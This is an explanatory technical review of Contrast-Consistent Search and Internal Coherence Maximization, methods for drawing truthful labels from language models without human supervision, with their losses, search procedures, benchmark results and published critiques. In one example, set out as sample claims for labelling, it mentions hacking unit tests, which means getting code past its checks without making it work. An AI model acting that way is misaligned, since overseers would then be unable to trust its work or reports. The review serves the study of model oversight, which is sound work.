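1. Write out each question twice, once with each answer. "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". These two texts are a contrast pair, and exactly one of them is true. For film reviews the two answers are "positive" and "negative".
2. Run the language model on both texts and record its activations at the end of each one, usually in the last layer. Each text yields a list of numbers (a vector), written φ(x⁺) for the Yes version and φ(x⁻) for the No version.
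3. Average the vectors of all the Yes versions and subtract that average from each of them. Do the same, separately, for the No versions.
4. Fit a probe that turns each adjusted vector into a number between 0 and 1, intended as the probability that the text is true: p(x) = σ(θ·φ(x) + b). Here θ holds one weight per activation, b is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
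5. To answer a question, average p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which are two estimates of the probability that the answer is Yes. Choose Yes if the average is above 0.5.

Step 3 matters because the most obvious difference between the two halves of a pair is the final word, "Yes" or "No". A probe that detected only that word would be logically consistent while answering Yes to everything. After the subtraction, each group averages zero, so no linear probe can give a high output for every Yes version and a low one for every No version.

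### The loss, worked through

The probe's weights are whatever minimises this quantity, averaged over all the pairs:

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]²

The left-hand term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The right-hand term is the confidence loss, which is zero when the probe assigns probability 0 to at least one of the two answers.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
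|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A probe that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly consistent but useless, so the loss includes a confidence term that penalises it. A probe that always outputs 0 would minimise the confidence term but is also useless, so the method needs the consistency term too.

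The table also shows that a constant output of 0.4 has a lower loss than a constant 0.5, because the confidence term rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. Fabien Roger (2023) calculated in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* that 0.20 is the lowest loss any constant output can reach, so a probe that has found something truth-like should have a loss well below 0.20 on questions it wasn't fitted to.

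### Which end of the direction means "true"

The top two rows of the table have the same loss, although one probe answers Yes and the other No. Swapping true and false throughout leaves every pair as consistent and confident as before. CCS therefore sorts the questions into two groups but does not determine which group has the answer Yes.

Burns, Ye and colleagues used the test labels to settle this. They scored each probe's answers both as given and reversed, and reported the higher accuracy, so a probe that got 30% right would count as 70%. This takes one bit of information from the labels for each test set. If a classifier flipped a coin for each of 400 test questions, picking the better direction would raise its expected score only from 50% to about 52%. However, a probe's mistakes on different questions tend to be correlated, so the choice can raise its score by much more.

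The paper also describes a way to do without the labels in principle. If two statements fall into different groups, one of them must be false, so the statement that joins them with "and" is also false. Whichever group the probe puts the joint statement in is therefore the false one. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky et al., 2023) used this kind of logic to make CCS fully unsupervised. Outside a benchmark, someone who already knows the answers to a few of the questions could also identify the false group.

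### Results against zero-shot prompts and supervised probes

The original experiments covered ten datasets, on sentiment, topic, inference between sentences, story endings, reading comprehension and physical common sense. They used 1,000 questions from each dataset (500 for one), with 60% for fitting the probe and 40% for testing. Each dataset had about nine prompt wordings. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* points out that all the datasets had balanced answers, which the method may depend on.

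The baselines for CCS were a calibrated zero-shot prompt and a supervised probe fitted to the same activations with the correct labels. Calibrating the prompt, by moving the decision threshold until the predictions split evenly between the two answers, raised its average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over datasets and prompt wordings. I have added scores for principal component analysis (PCA), a simpler method.

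| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | PCA on pair differences | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 65.7 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 89.8 |
| Mean of these five | 67.2 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 83.7 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 65.3 | 90.5 |

The mean leaves out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. CCS beat the prompt by 4.0 points on average, but T5 accounts for most of that, and the average lead over the other four models is just under 2 points. CCS closed only about a quarter of the gap between the prompt and the supervised probe. It scored 21.2 points above the 50% expected from guessing, which is about 63% of the supervised probe's 33.7-point gain.

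Another test gives better evidence that the activations contain information that the outputs don't. The researchers put a series of absurd answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The other models were mostly unaffected, and a prefix of correct answers had much the same effect as the absurd ones, so the drop may have come from the unusual prompt and had little to do with imitating falsehood.

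A test on DeBERTa is harder to explain away. The researchers used a version trained only to fill in masked words and put the answer in the middle of the prompt, so that the output at the end of the text was unlikely to be informative. On Amazon reviews, CCS reached 93.7%, compared with 71.6% for a zero-shot method adapted to the model.

### Contrast pairs do most of the work

Step 5 chooses Yes whenever p(x⁺) is larger than p(x⁻). Since σ always rises with its input, that is the same as

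θ·(φ(x⁺) − φ(x⁻)) > 0

Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) derive this in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*. They note that the constant b drops out, as does anything the two halves of a pair have in common, such as the subject of the question, so CCS classifies only by the difference within each pair.

If only the difference matters, a simpler method might do. PCA finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Burns, Ye and colleagues applied it to the pair differences and answered Yes or No according to which side of zero each difference fell on along that direction. PCA has no logical consistency term, yet it scored 70.1% against 71.2% for CCS. Since guessing scores 50%, PCA achieved about 95% of CCS's improvement over chance.

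The likeness isn't a coincidence. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, write X and Y for the positions of the Yes and No versions along some direction. Because step 3 has made both averages zero, the variance that PCA maximises is

Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY)

The squared terms are large when the texts lie far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term adds to the variance when X and Y have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. A direction with a lot of variance in the pair differences therefore tends to have a low CCS loss, whatever the direction represents.

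Other objectives do as well as CCS or better. Fry and colleagues fitted probes with several of them on five datasets and four sets of activations. CCS averaged 71.1% accuracy, PCA 73.1% and a supervised probe 86.7%, while randomly chosen probes averaged 63.9%. Their own objective rewards directions that push the two halves of each pair apart and penalises directions along which a pair's midpoint is far from zero. Its best version averaged 75.6%, but they used labels to set the balance between reward and penalty, so that result isn't label-free. When they set the objective to imitate CCS as closely as possible, it averaged 71.8%.

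They also recommend not treating the probe's outputs as probabilities. On one reading-comprehension dataset, CCS gave far more confident outputs for activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, which reads the input, than for those from its decoder, which writes the answer. But accuracy was 52.3% on the encoder and 97.8% on the decoder. Schouten and Bloem (2025) avoid step-by-step fitting by recasting CCS as an eigenvalue problem, which has an exact solution, and report accuracy similar to the original's.

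*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) also reports that CCS and PCA agreed more often than two independent methods with those accuracies would. All this suggests that both methods work because of the contrast pairs. Each pair contains the same question written out with each answer, so comparing the two versions cancels most of what the text is about, and what remains is often dominated by which answer is right.

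### Random probes and rival directions

Roger tested probes with random weights on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. He allowed the random probes the same choice of sign as CCS, and they averaged 75% on some of the easier datasets. He argues that future work should use random probes as the baseline instead of 50%. Fry and colleagues included this baseline, and in their results CCS closes about a third of the gap between a random probe and a supervised one.

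Roger also looked for alternatives to the direction CCS finds. He fitted one probe, then a second orthogonal to it (at right angles, so that it used none of the same information), then a third orthogonal to both, and so on. Accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA the first probe scored 92% and the second 91%. Combinations of these probes also tended to work, and he concluded that identifying the direction that corresponds to the model's beliefs, if one exists, would take at least 20 bits of further information.

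Third, he found that the loss on test questions was sometimes above 0.20, worse than that of the constant output. The probes had overfitted and often gave both halves of a pair a high probability, or both a low one. Their answers were still mostly right because the true half usually got the higher probability.

One of the CCS authors replied beneath the post and accepted most of this. The author thought the random-probe result might be peculiar to UnifiedQA and the easiest datasets, and that going from 75% to 95% would still cut the errors to a fifth. Twenty orthogonal probes would matter less if they classified the questions in the same way. The author also cared less than Roger about test loss, since a method without labels can be fitted to the same questions one wants answered. This last point is fair for accuracy, but accepting it means giving up the idea that a low loss is a sign of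 truth.

### Any yes-or-no feature can reach the best loss

Farquhar and colleagues proved that the CCS loss can't distinguish truth from other features. Take any rule h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. It could be whether the question mentions an animal, or the result of a coin toss. Define a probe by p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Then:

- the consistency loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0;
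- the confidence loss is [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0;
- the averaged prediction is ½[h + 1 − (1 − h)] = h.

This probe has the lowest loss possible, and its answers are the coin tosses. (A real probe's outputs never quite reach 0 or 1, so it can only approach zero loss.)

Their second theorem covers imperfect probes. It shows that any probe can be converted into one that has exactly the same loss and gives whatever answers you choose. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the chosen one, the conversion replaces both outputs for that pair with 1 minus their value. For example, outputs of 0.8 and 0.3 become 0.2 and 0.7. The consistency loss stays at 0.01, because (0.8 − 0.7)² = (0.2 − 0.3)². The original confidence loss would change from 0.09 to 0.04, so the theorem uses a corrected version that also rewards outputs near 1. This version is the square of the smallest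 of p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which is 0.2² = 0.04 both before and after.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but as Farquhar and colleagues say, this doesn't mean that a linear probe can express them or that fitting would find them. Still, a rough count suggests that the concern is reasonable. With one prompt wording, 600 training questions yield 1,200 vectors, and each of GPT-J's vectors has 4,096 entries. A linear probe with that many weights can probably fit almost any pattern of answers to its training questions, and Roger's overfitted probes are consistent with this. The pattern the probe learns would then depend on what is salient in the activations.

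### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues planted other features in the data to see what CCS would find. They used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, and two 11-billion-parameter models, T5 and a version of it trained to follow instructions. For each setting, they fitted 50 CCS probes from different random starting points and reported all of them, whereas the original paper kept only the one with the lowest loss out of ten.

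One experiment added the word "Banana" to the end of half the film-review prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the other half. The unsupervised methods had classified sentiment well with ordinary prompts on Chinchilla, but with the extra word their accuracy fell to 50%, the level of chance. PCA and a clustering method sorted the reviews by the added word instead, and a substantial number of the CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy. A supervised probe could still classify sentiment, so the model's activations still contained that information.

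Laurito and colleagues suggest that this happens because models also represent combinations of features, such as "positive" together with "Banana". The added word alone is the same in both halves of a pair, so its effect should cancel. Suppose that along some direction the positive and negative versions of a banana review sit at +1.5 and −1.5, and those of a shed review at +0.5 and −0.5. Step 3 subtracts the averages of the positive and negative versions, +1 and −1, which leaves the banana pair at +0.5 and −0.5 and the shed pair at −0.5 and +0.5. Each pair now has opposite values, which satisfies the consistency term, and which half is positive depends only on the added word.

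In a more realistic experiment, the prompt introduced a fictional character, Alice, as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her opinion that the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The unsupervised methods mostly predicted Alice's opinion and failed on the review itself. The instruction-trained model gave a similarly clear result only when the prompt restated her view several times. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may have found a representation of Alice's belief, or merely whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt.

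Alice's opinions were random, so they matched the review's sentiment half the time. A weak supervisor with 80% accuracy would agree with the sentiment on 80% of examples and with Alice on 50%, so a modest number of weak labels would be enough to tell the two features apart. CCS uses no labels, so it finds whichever feature is more salient.

In another experiment, Alice never stated an opinion about the text in question, but the worked examples in the prompt showed her answering wrongly whenever a text was about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. On company texts, almost half the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer, and the rest gave the right one. PCA and clustering stayed accurate.

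Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated methods to have the same problem. To predict text from the internet, a model benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of those sets of beliefs is about as consistent as the truth. Farquhar and colleagues therefore doubt Burns's suggestion that a model would represent only a few truth-like features, which would let a small amount of extra information identify the right one.

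### Cluster normalization

Laurito and colleagues proposed a repair that follows from their explanation. If the distracting word leaves a trace because step 3 subtracts one average from banana and shed reviews alike, the remedy is to subtract a separate average for each. Nobody has to know in advance what the distraction is:

1. Average the two activation vectors of each contrast pair. Whatever differs between the halves, including which of them is true, should cancel, and what they share remains.
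2. Run a clustering algorithm on these averages, so that pairs with similar shared features fall together.
3. Carry out step 3 of CCS, with its separate averages for Yes and No versions, inside each cluster.
4. Fit CCS or PCA as before.

In the example above, the banana cluster has averages of +1.5 and −1.5, and the shed cluster has averages of +0.5 and −0.5. Subtracting these averages leaves zero everywhere along that direction, so the probe has nothing to detect there.

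They tested it on film reviews with Mistral-7B, and the figures below are accuracy on the reviews' true sentiment.

| Distraction | Method | Ordinary normalization | Cluster normalization | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word added | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Random word added | PCA | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

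Both methods gain a lot when the distraction is random words, but they remain well below the supervised probe. CCS also gains a lot when the distraction is Alice's opinion, while PCA gains almost nothing. The distractions also had less effect here than Farquhar and colleagues had found. With Mistral-7B, few CCS probes followed Alice, even though their average accuracy was close to chance. When Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiment on three models with Alice as an anti-capitalist, CCS did well with either kind of normalization.

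The repair assumes that the average of a pair holds no information about the right answer. Laurito and colleagues say this seems to hold in practice but needs more investigation. It could fail for film reviews. Both halves of a pair contain the whole review, so their average might well reflect whether the review is favourable. If the pairs were clustered by whether the review was favourable, every pair in a cluster would have the same correct answer, and subtracting the cluster's averages would remove the difference that CCS looks for. The scores of 0.77 and 0.81 suggest that this mostly didn't happen here.

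Cluster normalization also does not make CCS less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Laurito and colleagues had Mistral-7B judge common claims, many of them chosen to exploit misconceptions. CCS scored 0.66 with a plain prompt and 0.76 when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith. With cluster normalization, the scores were 0.65 and 0.76. A supervised probe scored 0.81 with either prompt.

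## Internal coherence maximization

CCS requires only that the two halves of each contrast pair get opposite answers, and many features besides truth meet that condition. Internal coherence maximization (ICM) adds the condition that the model should be able to predict each label in the dataset from all the others. Wen and colleagues published the algorithm in June 2025 and revised the paper in January 2026. ICM produces labels from the base model's ordinary predictions, not its activations, and these labels can be used in a prompt or a fine-tuning run like any others.

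### The score

ICM gives each candidate set of labelled examples, D, a score:

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is mutual predictability. ICM takes one example at a time, puts all the others into the prompt with their current labels, and records the probability the base model assigns to the remaining example's label. P(D) is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

P(D) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples)

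P(D) would be zero if the model were certain of every label, and it becomes more negative as the labels become harder to predict. A value near zero suggests that the model can identify one rule that fits all the labels.

I(D) counts contradictions, using rules the experimenter supplies. On GSM8K, two solutions to the same problem can't both be correct if their final answers differ. On comparison tasks, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. ICM needs such rules because a set of identical labels has high mutual predictability regardless of the examples' content. A prompt in which every example is labelled "True" leads the model to expect another "True".

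The constant α, which starts at 50, sets the balance between the two terms. At that value the penalty for contradictions is light. Each contradictory pair lowers the score by 2 points, because the formula counts it in both orders, while a drop in a single label's probability from 0.95 to 0.90 lowers the score by 2.7.

### Four sentences about harmlessness

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims for the model to mark true or false:

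1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

(Hacking unit tests means getting a program past its automatic checks without making it work.) There are 16 ways to label the four claims. Claims 1 and 2 must have opposite labels, and so must 3 and 4, which leaves four ways. Wen and colleagues don't give numbers for the example, so the probabilities in this table are invented. Each row has one value for all four of its labels.

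| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label | α · P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.60 | −102.2 | 0 | −102.2 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.30 | −240.8 | 0 | −240.8 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The labelling in the third row treats honesty as harmless and correct code as harmful, so no single idea of harmlessness predicts all four labels. The fourth possible labelling has the same problem in reverse.

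The top two rows matter more for comparing ICM with CCS. Both labellings are perfectly regular, and one is the other with true and false swapped. CCS has no way to choose between them, but ICM can, because the base model has learned from ordinary text what "harmless" and "True" mean. This prior gives the labels in the top row a higher probability. It may not always be enough to rule out the swapped labels, though. Jerry Wei's team found that large models readily follow flipped labels in a prompt, so a thoroughly inverted set could also become quite predictable.

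With these numbers the bottom row scores highest, although it contains two contradictions. Wen and colleagues found that, in practice, searching for a high U(D) still left many contradictions, so their search includes a separate step that removes them.

### The search

A dataset of 2,560 yes-or-no questions has 2²⁵⁶⁰ possible labellings, too many to score them all. ICM searches for a good one with a method based on simulated annealing. The method often accepts changes that lower the score at first, and rarely does later, so that it doesn't get stuck on the first passable solution.

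1. Give random labels to eight randomly chosen examples and repair any contradictions among them.
2. Pick an example. It can be one that already has a label, which lets the search correct earlier mistakes. Unlabelled examples that share a consistency rule with labelled ones are about 100 times likelier to come up.
3. Put the other labelled examples in the prompt and give the new example whichever label the model finds most probable.
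4. Repair any contradiction this creates. For a contradictory pair, try every consistent combination of labels and keep the one with the highest U(D), if it improves the score.
5. Compare U(D) before and after. If it has risen, keep the change. If it has fallen by some amount d, keep the change with probability exp(−d/T), where T, the temperature, starts at 10 and declines.
6. Return to step 2.

Wen and colleagues illustrate one pass of ICM with simple sums. The set already contains "5 + 5 = 8", wrongly labelled true, and "3 + 4 = 7", labelled true. The model then labels a new example, "5 + 5 = 10", as true. The two answers to 5 + 5 can't both be right, so ICM scores two repaired sets, one in which only 8 is labelled correct and one in which only 10 is, and takes the better one to step 5. Without this repair, ICM could reject a correct new label because it conflicts with a wrong one already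 in the set.

The number of starting labels is a compromise between labelling nothing and labelling the whole dataset. With no labels, the model has only a zero-shot prompt and does little better than guessing. When Wen and colleagues started by labelling all of the data, either at random or with zero-shot predictions, the search often got stuck with poor labels.

Step 5 is strict because each new label adds its log probability to P(D), and a log probability is never above zero. The score rises only if the new example makes the existing labels easier to predict by enough to outweigh that negative term. A large α magnifies any fall, and Wen and colleagues sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 when the search was rejecting too many labels. They based this on the speed of the search, without consulting any correct answers. If a new label lowers the score by 5 points, ICM keeps it with probability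 0.61 at the first step and about 0.02 after a thousand steps, when the temperature has dropped to roughly 1.3.

On samples of 128 examples, the search averaged 2.0 passes per label on Alpaca, 2.5 on TruthfulQA (the test of common misconceptions) and 3.9 on GSM8K. Each pass takes a lot of compute, however, because recalculating P(D) requires one prediction for every labelled example, each with all the others in the prompt.

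People still write the consistency rules and the sentence that names the task, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B". Wen, Ankner and colleagues acknowledge in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, that the method still needs a task description because it gives limited control over how the resulting model behaves. A test of ICM is therefore a test of claim (b). The method fails when the description leaves out what the experimenters want, as with the poems about the sun.

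### Replacing long prompts with fine-tuning

The search above needs all the labelled examples to fit into one prompt. Conversations with a chatbot can run to thousands of tokens (word fragments) each, so only a few would fit. The search also labels one example at a time. For commercial training data, Wen and colleagues devised a variant that learns from the other labels by fine-tuning:

1. Label the whole dataset with the base model.
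2. In each group of examples linked by a consistency rule, find the label the model is most confident about and change the others to agree with it.
3. Split the data at random into several parts, called folds, keeping linked examples together.
4. For each fold, fine-tune a copy of the model on all the other folds and use it to relabel the fold it hasn't seen. Repair contradictions as in step 2.
5. Put the relabelled folds back together, fine-tune the model on the result, and repeat from step 3.

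Computing mutual predictability exactly would take a separate fine-tuned model for every example. Splitting 5,000 examples into ten folds reduces this to ten models per round, but each model is fine-tuned without 500 of the labels instead of just one.

The variant differs from the original in more than the amount of compute it uses. It never computes U(D), has no accept-or-reject step, and begins by labelling everything with the base model, a starting point that often trapped the smaller search. This makes it close to the bootstrapping in Zero-to-Strong, except that it also repairs contradictions and never has a model relabel examples it was trained on, since a fine-tuned model can memorise its training labels and repeat them.

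### Results on four tasks

Wen and colleagues used Llama 3.1 base models, with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and 70 billion for TruthfulQA and Alpaca. On GSM8K, the model judged whether a written solution was correct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped make the golden labels for this task by checking the intermediate steps. The training sets had 2,560 examples for GSM8K and TruthfulQA and 2,048 for Alpaca.

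The fourth task was to tell which of two blog posts had a male author. The researchers chose it because base models are much better at it than people are. Five annotators scored 60% on the test questions.

The table gives test accuracy in percent. The zero-shot figures are approximate.

| Task | Zero-shot | CCS | Labels from GPT-4o | Human-made or golden labels | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48 | 67.0 | 75.1 | 78.1 (golden) | 77.0 |
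| TruthfulQA | 60 | 63.0 | 81.9 | 92.0 (golden) | 90.9 |
| Alpaca | 50 | 53.0 | 65.2 | 65.5 (one person's opinion) | 68.0 |
| Author gender | not given | not given | 77.0 | 80.5 (golden) | 79.7 |

On the three tasks with golden labels, ICM came within 0.8 to 1.1 points of the score with those labels, about the size of the variation between runs. On GSM8K and TruthfulQA, it achieved about 96% of the improvement that golden labels made over a zero-shot prompt. Weak labels are less accurate than golden ones, so the same number of them would probably have added almost nothing on these benchmarks. A much larger number might add more, as Shrivastava and colleagues found with golden labels.

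The GPT-4o column shows whether labels from a more capable model would help. GPT-4o, a commercial chat model from OpenAI, answered each question ten times, and the majority answer became the label for fine-tuning Llama. Although OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a great deal of human feedback, Llama did worse on every task when fine-tuned on GPT-4o's labels than on its own, by 9 points on TruthfulQA.

CCS did much worse than ICM, even though the comparison favoured CCS. Wen and colleagues reported its best score over all the model's layers and both directions, and picking the best score requires knowing the right answers.

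Alpaca comes closest here to weak supervision by people, because its training labels come from single annotators. ICM's 2.5-point lead over those labels supports claim (c) on this task, though without golden training labels we can't tell how much higher a model could have scored. The author-gender result is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers also prompted the model with 48 human-labelled examples, but only 53.8% of the annotators' training labels were right, or about 26 out of 48. Those labels are barely more accurate than chance, whereas the weak supervisors in the experiments of Burns and colleagues are usually far more accurate.

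Wen and colleagues didn't trust their results at first, because the scores were "suspiciously close to training with actual labels". They repeated the experiments on other datasets and ran the algorithm on a copy of the data with the labels removed. One coauthor also replicated the findings with separate code on the base model of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Another worry is that Llama may have seen these benchmarks during pretraining, which nobody outside Meta can check. Wen and colleagues offer indirect evidence against this, including the model's near-chance zero-shot accuracy. That argument is weak because ICM raised the model's accuracy from 48% to 77% without giving it any answers, so a low zero-shot score doesn't show that the information is absent. Memorised answers could have been hidden in the same way. Their other points are stronger. They had rewritten the questions as true-or-false judgements,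 and earlier research had found signs of leaked benchmarks in Alibaba's Qwen models but not in Llama.

### Reward models and a chat assistant

Wen and colleagues also trained reward models on pairs of chatbot replies that ICM had labelled. They used RewardBench, a benchmark of paired replies in which one is known to be better, to compare these models with reward models trained on the human labels Anthropic uses for its commercial products.

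The June 2025 experiment drew on nearly 400,000 pairs from Claude 3.5 Haiku's training data. ICM labelled 6,000 of them, a first reward model trained on those labelled the rest, and a final one trained on everything scored 75.0%, against 72.2% for a model trained on human labels. The revised paper varies the size of the model and the amount of data, and the results are less one-sided:

- ICM improved with both. Its average score with 512 pairs was 0.63 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.74 for the larger Claude 4 Sonnet. With 5,000 pairs the scores were 0.69 and 0.79.
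- Training on 5,000 unlabelled pairs with ICM beat training on 512 human labels, by 15.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 6% for Claude 4 Sonnet.
- With 5,000 pairs on each side, ICM was slightly ahead for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but human labels were ahead for Claude 4 Sonnet.

Most of the reward models scored close to chance on two difficult parts of RewardBench, one on chat and one on mathematics, but the Claude 4 Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels scored 0.66. Wen and colleagues attribute this to ICM being limited by what the model can already do, and they expect ICM to do better than human labels for future models with superhuman abilities. The evidence so far points against that expectation, since the more capable of the two models was the one that gained from human labels. The labels added something that ICM did not, perhaps by teaching Claude 4 Sonnet something new or by drawing out an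 ability that ICM had missed. Because these labels were of high quality, the result doesn't show that weak ones would have done the same.

Wen and colleagues then trained chat assistants by reinforcement learning, in which a reward model scores a model's replies and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In the first version of the paper, they trained two assistants from the Claude 3.5 Haiku base model for 20,000 episodes (rounds of practice), one with each kind of reward model. The assistant trained without human labels won 60% of head-to-head comparisons. In the revised paper, the runs lasted 250,000 episodes, and the two assistants were level on average. The one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code, where Wen and colleagues suspect the human labels were better. It also learned faster, about 2.5 times as fast on chat.

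Another Anthropic reward model judged the assistants each time, one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the first version and one from Claude 4 Opus in the second. No humans judged them, so the scores measure how highly a model that Anthropic had trained for the same purpose rates each assistant. Because the judge changed, the longer training may not be the reason the result moved from a 60% win rate to a draw.

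### Perturbed labels, bad starts and missing rules

On every task, ICM's labels worked substantially better as examples in Llama's prompt than a second set of labels with the same accuracy but randomly placed errors. Wen and colleagues made the second set to test whether ICM succeeds because these tasks tolerate wrong labels, in which case any reasonably accurate set would work as well as golden labels.

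Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) found the same in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, where models predicted the opinions of particular groups, such as the people of one country or the supporters of one party. They randomly altered ICM's labels while keeping accuracy within half a point of the original, and averaged the results over five such alterations. ICM's original labels beat the altered ones by about eight points on two sets of survey questions and by less on two other datasets. On one of the surveys, the altered labels worked no better than a prompt with no examples.

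Both teams conclude that labels help when they are coherent with one another according to the model, and that accuracy alone isn't enough. A simpler explanation may be that ICM's mistakes are ones the model was already inclined to make, so they change its predictions little, while random mistakes pull it away from answers it would have got right. Neither experiment shows whether a weak supervisor's labels would act more like ICM's or like randomly corrupted ones. A weak supervisor's mistakes follow patterns, unlike random ones, but the patterns come from a different model.

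Wen and colleagues also tested how the starting labels affect accuracy on TruthfulQA, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Eight random labels gave about the same average accuracy as eight golden ones, with slightly more variation. When all eight were wrong, accuracy dropped only moderately, because later passes can correct early mistakes. It would be useful to repeat this test on a larger model, because larger models follow misleading examples more faithfully.

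Removing the consistency rules lowered accuracy only a little on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca the search then almost always ended with the same label on everything. Wen and colleagues think that ICM's performance comes mostly from mutual predictability and that the rules mainly prevent such collapses. On the forum page where they announced the paper, a researcher who had supervised follow-up experiments later questioned whether mutual predictability is essential. Shrivastava and colleagues have since compared ICM with simpler methods on the same datasets.

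### Moral judgements and group opinions

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to moral questions using four open base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On 2,024 everyday judgements, such as whether it's polite to quit a job without notice, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for every model, including the smallest Llama, which had been barely better than chance zero-shot.

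A second benchmark, ETHICS, sorts its questions by moral theory. The gains were largest on commonsense morality, where accuracy rose from 65% to 86% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 67% to 96% for Mistral-7B. On utilitarian questions, which ask which of two situations is more pleasant, the same two models reached only 60%, from 52% and 49%. This kind of comparison may be less salient to the models than right and wrong, but the two could equally lack the ability to make it, since the larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 82%.

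Fine-tuning on ICM's labels matched fine-tuning on human labels on most tasks. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, though, because Alizadeh and colleagues describe fine-tuning base models on ICM's labels and chat models on human labels.

Their third test needs even more caution because the desired answer is always yes. It contains 8,094 statements that a certain group of people has, or should have, a certain human right, and any denial counts as bias. The error rate was 11.97% for the base models, 9.85% for the chat models and 4.1% for ICM. But a search that drifted towards giving every statement the same label, as happened on Alpaca without consistency rules, would score almost perfectly here without any moral judgement if that label were yes.

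Mahbub and colleagues show more clearly when the model's prior is no longer enough. With Llama 3.1 70B, examples labelled by ICM predicted group opinions about as well as examples with the true survey answers, at 71.7% against 71.2% on questions put to people in 13 countries and 81.9% against 81.0% on American political questions. Smaller models recovered only about half to two-thirds of the gain from true answers on the international questions. For the smallest model they tested, OLMo-3-7B, ICM's examples made predictions worse on three of four datasets.

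The method also did poorly for some countries, including Nigeria, possibly because the pretraining data contained little text from them. Mahbub and colleagues then revealed the true answers to the four questions on which ICM was least certain and ran the search again with these answers fixed. Accuracy for Nigeria rose by more than 30 points, to 70%. Revealing four randomly chosen answers instead gave 42%. They used a single random seed, so luck may account for part of the difference, but the result suggests that a few labels can help a lot if they cover questions on which the prior is wrong.

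## Which parts of internal coherence maximization are needed

ICM combines several techniques, some of which might raise accuracy on their own. In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested the less compute-intensive ones, separately and in combination, without the mutual-predictability score. They used the same four datasets and Llama base models as the ICM paper. Fabien Roger worked on both projects.

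### The ingredients, run separately

All the methods start from a truth score, which is positive when the model finds "True" a more probable next word than "False".

- **Random labels.** Draw a few training examples, mark half of them True and half False at random, and put them above each test question.
- **Enforced consistency.** On Alpaca, each pair of replies appears twice, as "A is better than B" and as the reverse. Label the statement with the higher truth score True and the other False. On GSM8K, label the highest-scoring solution to a problem True, along with any others that reach the same number, and label the rest False. If no solution scores above zero, label them all False.
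- **Bootstrapping.** Have the model label a batch of examples zero-shot. Use eight of its predictions, half of them True, as the examples in a prompt that labels a new batch, and use that batch's predictions in a final prompt with 128 examples (32 if the labels are for fine-tuning).
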